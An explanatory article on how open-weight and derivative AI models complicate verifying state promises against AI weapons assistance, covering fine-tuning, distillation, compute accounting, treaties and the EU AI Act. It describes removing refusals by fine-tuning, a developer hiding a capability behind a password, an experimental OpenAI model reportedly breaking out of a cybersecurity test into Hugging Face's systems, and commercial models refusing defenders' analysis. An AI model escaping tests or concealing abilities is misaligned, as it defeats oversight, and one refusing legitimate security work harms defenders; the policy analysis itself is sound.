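# Open-weight and derivative AI models in the verification of national commitments against weapons assistance

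## Open weights, derivatives and a promise to prevent weapons assistance

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Examples include DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5 from China, and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States. These models complicate a proposal in international AI policy that states promise to keep AI under their jurisdiction from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or mount serious cyberattacks. Such a promise is of little use without verification, the process by which states judge whether others are keeping an agreement. When a model runs only on a company's servers, an inspector can question the company and examine the servers, but may be unable to do either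 for a downloaded model.

### What publishing the weights permits

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of weights, and produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. The trained weights are stored in ordinary files. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The largest open models have more than a hundred times as many weights and need several data-centre chips to run, but anyone with a credit card can rent these chips.

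People often call these models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the term as imprecise shorthand, since the developers usually withhold the training data and code. The weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, but they don't show an outsider what went into its training.

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, and users can reach it only through the developer's service. The developer can therefore watch for a customer who repeatedly asks about nerve agents, and close the account. If someone finds a wording that defeats the model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the new version at once. The developer can also switch the model off.

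Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see the prompts people enter when they run the model on other machines, and it can't make them switch to an improved version. Users can also bypass the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. They can choose not to run a separate filter alongside the model, and they can train the model to stop refusing requests.

No one can recall the files either, so a government that discovers a year later that it should have stopped a release cannot undo it. Deleting a model from a model hub, a website that hosts models for download, stops new downloads from that address but doesn't remove the copies people already have. Those copies cross borders easily. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China (2026) that China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western hub, yet Chinese companies account for 41 percent of the models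 that people download from it.

Closed models can also escape their developer's control if someone steals the weights. While the developer does keep control, its restrictions can get in the way of legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in the summer of 2026 after an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but these refused to handle some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described the incident to the UN Security Council in September and argued that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was the bigger risk. Because refusals can stop defenders as well as attackers, some people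 who remove them from models have a respectable reason, and a state that wants to ban the practice has to take those people into account.

### Derivatives, and how distillation differs

A derivative is a model that starts from another model's weights. Most people make one by fine-tuning, which means training the published weights further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of what the original model cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. Fine-tuning on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers produces a refusal-removed model, which hubs often label "uncensored".

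An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Suppose one layer of the model is a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation, the most common method, the trainer keeps *W* fixed and learns two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then calculates with *W* + *BA*. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the layer. They can be shared as a separate file, which is useless without the original model.

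Compression needs no new data. It stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so the 16-gigabyte model above shrinks to about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. The model's behaviour changes little, although every number in the file may be different. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually relatives of the same size and design. The simplest method is an average, (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/2, which an ordinary computer can calculate without any training. The merged model can have one parent model's skill in chemistry and the other's lack of refusals.

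People apply these operations one after another. For example, one person compresses a merge of two fine-tuned models, and another trains an adapter for the result. The chain of models a derivative descends from is called its lineage, and no one along the chain is required to record it.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. A trainer puts many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student can differ in size and design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Because the trainer needs only the answers, a closed model can serve as the teacher, and its abilities can end up in an open-weight model without anyone stealing its files. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that on September 8, 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms,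 including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", a charge that Beijing called groundless.

A model can be a derivative of one model and a distillation of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a set of small models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1. Their weights are somewhat changed versions of Qwen's or Llama's, but they learned their way of reasoning from R1. A rule that traced models by their weights would therefore lead to Alibaba or Meta, while one that traced them by their abilities would lead to DeepSeek.

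### What the promise would forbid

In a weapons-assistance commitment, a state would promise to prevent AI under its jurisdiction from assisting with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons or serious cyberattacks. The promise would target what researchers call uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what other available means allow. It would cover coaching a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen, but not explaining how vaccines work.

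Two expressions in the promise are ambiguous. AI "under its jurisdiction" might mean models from firms that the state regulates, models on servers in its territory, or models that people use there. An open-weight model's developer, servers and users can be in three different countries. "Prevent" might require the state to take reasonable precautions, or to ensure that weapons assistance never occurs.

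No binding international AI agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it long predates AI that people could ask for such help, and it has no inspectorate. At the Security Council on September 23, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a commitment specific to AI. According to Roytburg, he suggested that governments begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

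### Talks between the United States and China

Any such promise would depend heavily on the United States and China, which make the most capable models. Chinese firms lead in open weights. According to a Mozilla count that Hall cites, seven of the ten models that developers used most through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

The American and Chinese governments have been slow to find a format for discussing it. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch and lists the approach to open-source models among the matters that a new dialogue has to settle. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US media reported that three AI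 topics were on the agenda: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Loke and Casper relay those reports in The Wire China but add that neither side had officially confirmed them. The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials thus discussed AI alongside tariffs.

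Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, differed slightly in wording. The White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

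On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders made public a narrower set of results after they met on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global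 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions a pledge on weapons assistance or any understanding about open weights. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the nearest thing to a working instrument, and it suits closed models much better than open ones. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, though public statements had not revealed who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before Shenzhen. The developer of a closed model has logs and may notice an incident, but if the model was downloaded, possibly nobody in its country of origin will hear of the incident. It is also unclear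 whose model it is if someone abroad has altered it.

### One model, four states

Suppose states A, B, C and D have all made the promise. A firm in A trains a model, checks that it refuses to help with weapons, and publishes the weights. A programmer in B fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses any request and uploads the result to a hub in C. A user in D downloads the file, disconnects the computer from the internet and gets competent help with growing a dangerous bacterium.

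A's government can report that its firm tested the model before release and that the model refused. The version that gave the help did not exist at the time, and nobody in A made it. B's government can reply that its programmer did not train the model on biology. The model's knowledge of bacteria came from its training in A, and the programmer, who never asked it about weapons, removed the refusals because they obstructed security research, much as they had obstructed Hugging Face. Officials in C can point out that the hub stores millions of files, that this one never ran on a computer in C, and that the hub took it down on the day someone complained. D has a law against biological weapons and will prosecute the user if the police find out. Its government could not have known what the user was doing without watching every private computer in the country.

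All four accounts can be true even though the user got the help. If "prevent" means taking reasonable precautions, perhaps no state broke its promise. If it means that the help must never occur, D has failed, and A, B and C may have too, although none of them could have stopped the user at the time.

Small changes to the scenario shift the blame. If the programmer uploads only an adapter, the hub in C never hosts a working model, and the user combines the adapter with an original obtained lawfully from A. If the programmer distils A's model into a new one, the new model retains knowledge from A's model but none of its weights. If the programmer adds biological knowledge that the original lacked, A's test was accurate but gave D no information about the danger.

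The four governments would first have to settle what each of them can vouch for. Loke and Casper are hopeful that two rivals could check compliance without trusting each other, because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights. This works for the file that the firm in A released. Researchers can inspect the altered version only while a hub displays it, and they have no access to a copy that somebody changed at home and never uploaded.

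They would also have to decide whether the duty covers the original release or what others later make of the model. The release is a single event involving a firm that a regulator can find, but covering it would make A responsible for what strangers do with the model. The refusals disappeared in the later versions, but covering those would extend the duty to every country with a programmer able to make them.

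The firm in A tested a model that refused, while the user in D ran one that did not. It is unclear whether any test at release could have measured the uplift that the user would eventually get. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release nevertheless rests on the assumption that a test at that point reveals something lasting about the danger.

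## What verification proposals assume about model weights

Most researchers who have proposed ways for states to check each other's AI activities start with chips. Anyone can copy weights without leaving a trace, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings, use a great deal of power and come from a handful of factories.

Three reports describe how inspectors could use this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford) covers everything from sharing research to the joint regulation of data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that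 occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. All three focus on what happens inside data centres and discuss published weights only briefly.

### Counting chips and their work

The schemes differ in their hardware but follow much the same steps. Owners of large computing clusters declare their chips, and companies that use the clusters declare what they used them for. Baker and colleagues want these declarations to include weights, training data and code, which software could examine without any foreign official seeing them.

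Inspectors then look for chips that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards, using visits and security cameras, than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Next, the inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping known as compute accounting. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and the inspectors examine a period of 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The chips could have done 21.6 million chip-hours of work. The inspectors confirm what 20.5 million of these were for, and they are confident that the state has hidden no more than 500 further chips. If *N* is the number of declared chips, *H* the most that could be hidden, *T* the hours in the period and *V* the confirmed chip-hours, the unexplained remainder is at most

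(*N* + *H*)*T* − *V* = 10,500 × 2,160 − 20,500,000 = 2,180,000 chip-hours.

If a forbidden training run needs at least 5 million chip-hours, the state cannot have carried one out in that period.

The inspectors also have to check that the declared work is genuine and that the rules allow it. They can repeat parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and test the finished model for forbidden abilities. Staff interviews, whistleblower programmes, power meters and devices that record traffic between chips give them independent ways to detect false declarations.

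Much of what these proposals require does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Whistleblower programmes and visits to count chips need no new technology and could start much sooner.

### Where the count fails

The accounting works because the forbidden activity uses an enormous amount of computation. Once a developer has published a model's weights, most of that computation is already done, and the remaining work is small enough to fall within the inspectors' margin of error. Suppose that removing a model's refusals takes eight chips for a day, or 192 chip-hours. The unexplained remainder in the example above could include more than 11,000 such jobs.

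People can also do this work on chips that nobody counts. Harack and colleagues put the cost of creating the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars, but observe that people can modify an open one and put it to limited use on consumer hardware for thousands. Inspectors could try to cover smaller machines, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end consumer gaming cards have the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. To check how people use clusters of that size, a state would have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their scheme, partly to limit government intrusion, and concede that a leading model might be dangerous even when few people run it.

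This gap is serious for weapons assistance, because a single user may need only a few long conversations. Inspectors would not see these conversations on a private computer, and they would have trouble catching them even in a monitored data centre. If inspectors read one percent of all exchanges at random, they have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing any part of a 50-exchange conversation.

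All three groups therefore rely on containment when they consider how to control the use or alteration of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. Their most promising answer is to secure a data centre so that the weights cannot leave it, and then monitor it closely. Baker and colleagues think that two of their six verification methods, chip security features and devices that record traffic between chips, might extend to small-scale use. Their example is a model whose weights remain encrypted except on monitored chips. Harack and colleagues call fine-tuning "nearly impossible to fully govern if model weights are spread widely". To guarantee that nobody alters a model against the rules, they would either confine its copies to a few secured places or make it extremely expensive to fine-tune. A developer who publishes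 the weights can no longer confine them, and researchers have only begun to explore models that resist fine-tuning.

A stricter rule could bar monitored data centres from running any model that inspectors do not recognise. Harack and colleagues consider this but doubt that it is practical when so many people use open models. Inspectors would be as unfamiliar with a hospital's fine-tuned model as with one whose refusals had been removed, and someone would have to examine and register each one. People with their own hardware could also ignore the rule.

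If the developer of a leading model publishes its weights immediately, governments also lose the time to understand its abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Baker and colleagues see providing that time as the purpose of verification. They expect violations to become easier as chips and training methods improve, so they don't think verification can keep a given ability out of circulation for ever.

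### What inspectors can still check

The original training run is equally large and visible whatever the developer later does with the model. So that others can check the run, the developer records a complete plan, including the data, code and starting weights, and saves copies of the weights during training. An inspector picks two saved copies, repeats the training from the earlier one with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later one, apart from small differences caused by hardware. If enough of these stretches match, the model very probably came from the declared data and methods. If the model is open-weight, anyone can then confirm that the file on the hub is the one the inspector examined.

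This record would help to settle disputes about who is to blame when a model gives dangerous help. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector cannot tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the developer's safeguards were poor or somebody later trained them away. In the example of the four states, a verified training record would show what the firm in A had put into its model, but not what the programmer in B did to it.

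Training checks have limits that matter particularly for biology. If states agreed to keep certain laboratory protocols out of training data, a developer could still add a small amount of forbidden data with very little computing. For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect to be able to verify a rule covering 90 percent of a model's data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. Harack and colleagues warn that even perfect compliance might not be enough, because a capable model could work out dangerous methods from ordinary published science.

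Inspectors also have to check an open-weight model before its publication, because nobody can recall published weights. Harack and colleagues accept inspections some time after training, and even see advantages in delay, since a state may be more willing to hand over older secrets. One arrangement they describe, however, would lock the training hardware until inspectors had approved the plan, and states could add a second approval before release.

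Publishing a model is easy to observe, and Harack and colleagues count it among the acts so obvious that states need no special system to verify them. Inspectors can list the models that a country's firms have released and ask for each one's test records. They can still detect anyone who trains a published model further on thousands of chips, and they can examine commercial services that run derivatives in large data centres.

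### Four claims a state might make

Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has an ability by using it, as it can show it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. It is much harder to show that it lacks the ability, or that no team in the country is working on it. Inspectors therefore start from what the state has declared and search for omissions. They also concentrate on things in limited supply, such as chips, because the more of these a state has accounted for, the fewer are left for secret work.

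Verification methods that rely on declarations or on counting a limited supply do not work well for derivative models. People who alter a model at home declare nothing, and the supply is not limited because anyone with one copy can make more.

How serious this problem is depends on what the state is trying to prove. It might claim that it tested and authorised every release, that the released file does not help with weapons, that nobody can turn the file into a model that does, or that nobody received such help.

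"We tested and authorised every release" is a claim about the state's own conduct and that of the firms it regulates. Dated test results, signed authorisations and testimony from the staff involved would support it. Baker and colleagues explain that a rule requiring work is easier to verify than one forbidding it, because inspectors need only confirm that the declared work took place. The word "every" adds the negative claim that no firm released a model without testing it, but the public list of releases makes this easier to check. An untested release from a national firm would refute the state's claim, as would a test dated after the release or proof that the firm tested one file and published another. An anonymous upload by an employee might escape notice for a while. The claim can also be true but provide little assurance if the tests were bad.

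A state goes further if it declares that the model file, as released, does not help with weapons. Rival governments and universities can download the same file and test the claim. One reproducible exchange in which the unaltered model gives competent help refutes it, but no number of refusals fully proves it. Harack and colleagues advise treating test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users keep discovering abilities for months after release. They also describe how a dishonest developer could train a model to reveal an ability only to someone who enters a password. A careful state would therefore declare only that this exact file scored below a stated level on named tests. This claim is less reassuring, but rivals can check it by repeating the tests.

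The claim "Nobody can turn this file into a model that helps" covers all feasible derivatives, including those not yet made. One working derivative refutes it, and the person who makes it may have no connection with the state. The state can support the claim only with failed attempts to make one. If skilled testers with a large budget spend a month trying to produce a dangerous version and fail, that is good evidence about people with similar skill, money and data, but weaker evidence about someone who, a year later, has a better method or merges the model with one that did not exist during the test. The state can truthfully report what its testers tried, but that is again a statement about its own conduct.

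The public would most like to hear that nobody was helped. A state could support this claim by pointing to the absence of attacks, arrests and reports from worried acquaintances, but these would also be absent if a user were making progress undetected. Conversations found on a seized computer could disprove the claim, but investigators would still have to establish that the model had provided uplift. The conversations may not show whether the user was an attacker. Harack and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which is legitimate when a defender asks for it and misuse when a criminal does, although the model's answers may be identical. Decisive evidence against the claim may therefore arrive only after an attack.

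### Whether nuclear-style verification fits

Pan and Cheng (2025), in the *Arms Control Today* article *Unleashing AI for Peace*, go further than the three reports and call an approach modelled on nuclear verification "no longer sufficient". They cite DeepSeek's model, which was cheap to train, free to modify and able to run on local hardware. They argue that once a terrorist can use such a model without connecting to a company's data centre, nobody can detect the misuse, enforce the safeguards or verify what the model is for. Pan also co-wrote the Oxford report, with many others. The report and the article are compatible, since the report deals mainly with what states do in data centres and the article with what non-state groups do outside them.

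Their argument is strong against a promise that nobody was helped, or that no derivative could help. If someone removes plutonium from a store, a nuclear inspector can detect the loss by weighing what remains and checking it against careful accounts. But copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so there is no loss to find.

Pan and Cheng's account of DeepSeek conflates training powerful models with running them, which the other researchers treat separately. They write that neither requires a billion-dollar company any longer. Baker and colleagues maintained a few months later that leading developers still needed thousands of chips, and that DeepSeek's R1 had not changed this. If Baker and colleagues are right, inspectors can still monitor the training of the most capable models, although downloaded models escape inspection when people run or alter them.

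Pan and Cheng propose that governments tax AI products, much as they might tax pollution, according to each product's assessed potential to contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict access to the most dangerous models. Companies could offset part of it by funding work against proliferation, such as building tools that detect smuggling. Countries that neglected their obligations would face tariffs. The tax would influence a firm deciding whether to publish its weights, but it would have little effect on a programmer who earns nothing from giving away a model whose refusals have been removed.

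The scheme also depends on the kind of verification that still works. Officials need an honest assessment of the right model to set the tax. Before trading partners can impose a tariff on a country for neglecting its duties, they have to establish whether it tested its firms' models and what it did with the results. Pan and Cheng leave monitoring compliance to a future group of government experts, who would need much the same evidence as inspectors checking that a state had tested and authorised every release.

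## Legal rules on who answers for a modified model

Before a state can declare that it tested and authorised every release, its law has to specify who must do the testing, and whether they must test only the model they publish or also the modified versions others could make from it. No treaty settles these questions for AI. Older weapons treaties, newer AI statutes and export controls each settle part of them, but they place the duty on different people.

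### Release, modifier, host or user

In the four-state example, a firm in A published a model, a programmer in B removed its refusals, a hub in C hosted the modified model, and a user in D got help with a dangerous bacterium. The law could hold any of them responsible.

The firm that publishes the original model is the easiest to regulate. It has an address and money, it knows what data the model learned from, and it is the last party that can stop the weights from spreading. Before release, it could leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data, or pay a specialist to remove the model's refusals and test the result. But the firm never meets the people who download its model and has no control over them. If it had to guarantee that no derivative would ever help with a weapon, its only safe course would be to publish nothing, and many harmless users would lose a model they rely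 on.

The strength of this objection depends on how foreseeable the change was. A firm that expects others to remove a model's refusals within days can hardly claim that it released only the version that refuses. It also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to the risk from models and information already available. If equally capable models are in circulation, withholding this one protects few people. But every developer can make that argument in turn, and then nobody answers for a danger that grows a little with each release.

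The programmer in B made the change and knew what it was. A duty on modifiers does not restrict ordinary publication, much as the law punishes the person who saws off a shotgun and not the manufacturer. But modifiers are numerous and often anonymous, and many live in countries that would impose no such duty. Assessing whether a modified model helps with biological weapons takes specialists, so few hobbyists could do it. And if five people make small changes one after another, perhaps none of them alone made the model dangerous.

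A hub can still act against a particular file after a complaint, at a point when the firm in A no longer can. There are also far fewer hubs than modifiers. But the hub did not make the file, it cannot check millions of uploads for biological knowledge, and people can share files without it.

The user in D is the only one of the four who wants a weapon. A duty on users does not burden people with innocent purposes, and most countries already have the necessary criminal law. But police rarely learn of such a user early, and the threat of prison may not deter someone planning mass murder.

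A state can impose all four duties at once. The duty on the firm is the most useful for satisfying other states, because it produces dated documents about a known company. A duty on modifiers or users mostly produces a statute and an occasional prosecution. Legislators can also lighten the firm's burden while still covering derivatives, by making the firm answer only for testing against changes it could foresee. Somebody then has to decide which changes are foreseeable and how hard the testers should try.

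### What the weapons treaties forbid

In Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, members promise not to transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". They also promise not to "in any way" assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

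Article III's ban on transfers covers the items in Article I of the treaty: biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, and weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. A general-purpose language model is none of these. The ban on assistance covers a broad range of help but names only states and their organisations as recipients, so on a literal reading it does not cover help for a lone terrorist. The treaty's review conferences have declared that Article III extends to recipients below the level of the state, but the words they rely on, "any recipient whatsoever", come from the ban on transfers.

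Article IV deals with private people. It requires each member to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the development, production or acquisition of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that in practice this means passing national laws. The article does not mention software that might help people make these weapons.

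Lawyers could try to interpret existing legal language broadly enough to cover AI models. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that non-proliferation treaties govern laboratory-made DNA and RNA, partly because a treaty's meaning can evolve and partly because its rules do not depend on the technology used. Synthetic DNA is an easier case than AI because it can become part of the weapon itself, whereas model weights can only supply knowledge.

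The Chemical Weapons Convention is wider. In Article I(1)(d), reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists' website, each member promises never to assist, encourage or induce "in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and "anyone" includes a lone terrorist. Article VII requires members to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The national law that the treaty requires would therefore cover a company that assisted a private poisoner.

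Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside the two conventions. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also have laws against financing such attempts or acting as an accomplice in them, and must control related materials, a term that includes technology on national control lists. The resolution does not require a state to list model weights, but a state that listed certain weights would have to control them. Neither the resolution nor the two conventions cover cyberattacks, so that part of a weapons-assistance commitment would need new wording.

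### Whether publication can be assistance

If a user in D gets real help from a model, did the firm in A assist that user by publishing the weights for everyone?

The phrase "in any way, anyone" gives a prosecutor a good initial argument. Help is still help when other people receive it too. If a government left printed instructions for making nerve agent in every post office, few people would accept the excuse that it had no particular reader in mind.

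Publishing a general-purpose model may not count as assistance, however, because assisting someone usually means contributing to a project of theirs, and the publisher contributes to millions of projects it knows nothing about. University chemistry departments also contribute to projects they know nothing about, and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The comparison with a university is fair for a model trained on ordinary science, but it would be a poor defence for somebody who fine-tuned a model on weapons protocols and advertised it for weapons work.

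Most of the practical disagreement is about how much a publisher must know to be liable. A publisher might intend that someone build a weapon, know that a particular person plans to, be aware that some unknown downloader very probably will, or fail to realise the risk when they should have. Developers of open-weight models will almost never fall into either of the first two groups, so their potential liability depends on whether the law extends to the third or fourth.

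The mental element required for liability varies even within US law. A federal statute makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use the instructions for a violent federal crime. Without that intent, a person is guilty only if they give the instructions to somebody whose violent plans they know about. Publishing the instructions openly with a vague expectation that one reader may be dangerous is not enough. US export regulations use a lower standard, under which "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen. If a treaty used the word "assist" without specifying the mental element, one member could adopt the first standard and another the second, and both could report full compliance.

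### When the state itself is at fault

A state is not normally responsible for a private firm's conduct. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The state would be directly responsible for the release if a government laboratory published the weights, but if a company did, the state would answer only for how it regulated the company. The articles also cover a state that knowingly aids another state's wrongful act, but this rule does not cover a user who acts alone.

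International law generally requires states to exercise due diligence over private conduct, meaning reasonable efforts given what the state knew and could do. The International Court of Justice explained this standard in its 2007 ruling on Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but does not breach the duty merely because its efforts fail. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.

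In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the standard of diligence can rise with new scientific knowledge and with the riskiness of the activity. If courts read "prevent" in a weapons-assistance commitment as setting a similar standard, precautions that satisfy them today might not satisfy them later. Once researchers have shown repeatedly that people can remove refusals from published models, a government that accepts a test of the version that still refuses has trouble arguing that it could not have known of the risk.

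The 2007 judgment creates a problem for verification because the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. By analogy, a government that let its firms publish untested models for years might not be in breach until a user got dangerous help, and nobody may ever discover that this happened. For inspectors to be able to find violations earlier, negotiators would have to write a separate duty to test. A state would breach that duty on the day it allowed an untested release, whether or not anyone came to harm.

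### Europe's one-third rule

Among AI statutes, the European Union's AI Act is the most explicit about modification. It places most obligations on a model's provider, the person or company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. However, it does not specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. As an indicator, the Commission uses computing. If *C* is the number of operations (FLOP) that went into training the original model and *M* the number used for the modification, the modifier becomes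 a provider when

*M* > *C*/3.

Modifiers often cannot find out *C*. If the original model is classed as having systemic risk, they may then use a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes such risk). For other general-purpose models, they may use about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³). These are roughly the lowest values that *C*/3 could take in each class, so a developer who publishes its training compute will usually raise the threshold for everyone who modifies its model.

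A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

Under the Act, providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Providers lose these exemptions if the model has systemic risk, and must then test it adversarially, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, just as they would for a closed model. Protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the EU market, and the uploader is the provider, not the hub.

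Neither the Act nor the guidelines directly settle who is responsible for a modification below the line, as the law firm Orrick observes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider unless the modifier markets the result under their own name. The original provider may be able to do little to meet that responsibility, because the Act does not require modifiers to tell it what they changed. Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties and audit rights, which work for commercial customers but are hard to apply under a licence that lets anybody download and alter the model. The Commission allows open licences to contain reasonable safety restrictions, which would give the firm in A a claim against the programmer in B if it learned who that was.

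Orrick also finds it unclear whether a series of small modifications would be counted together. The European Commission says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission still bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### California's attempt to cover derivatives

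In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the original developer of a model to take account of what others would do to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It remains the most detailed attempt to cover derivative models in a safety statute, and its text changed considerably before it passed.

The March draft was the strictest. Before using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to create a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers who ruled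 it out had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Those who could not were still allowed to train the model, but they had to use safeguards and impose reasonable requirements on people who made derivatives.

This draft covered the right model, the one the user in D would run. It also called for developers to swear to the limits of a model that did not exist yet and would be used by experts they had never met.

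By June the legislators had dropped that determination. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyses a version of the bill based on "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more computing than that became the developer of a new covered model and took on the developer's duties. The committee assured open-source programmers that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

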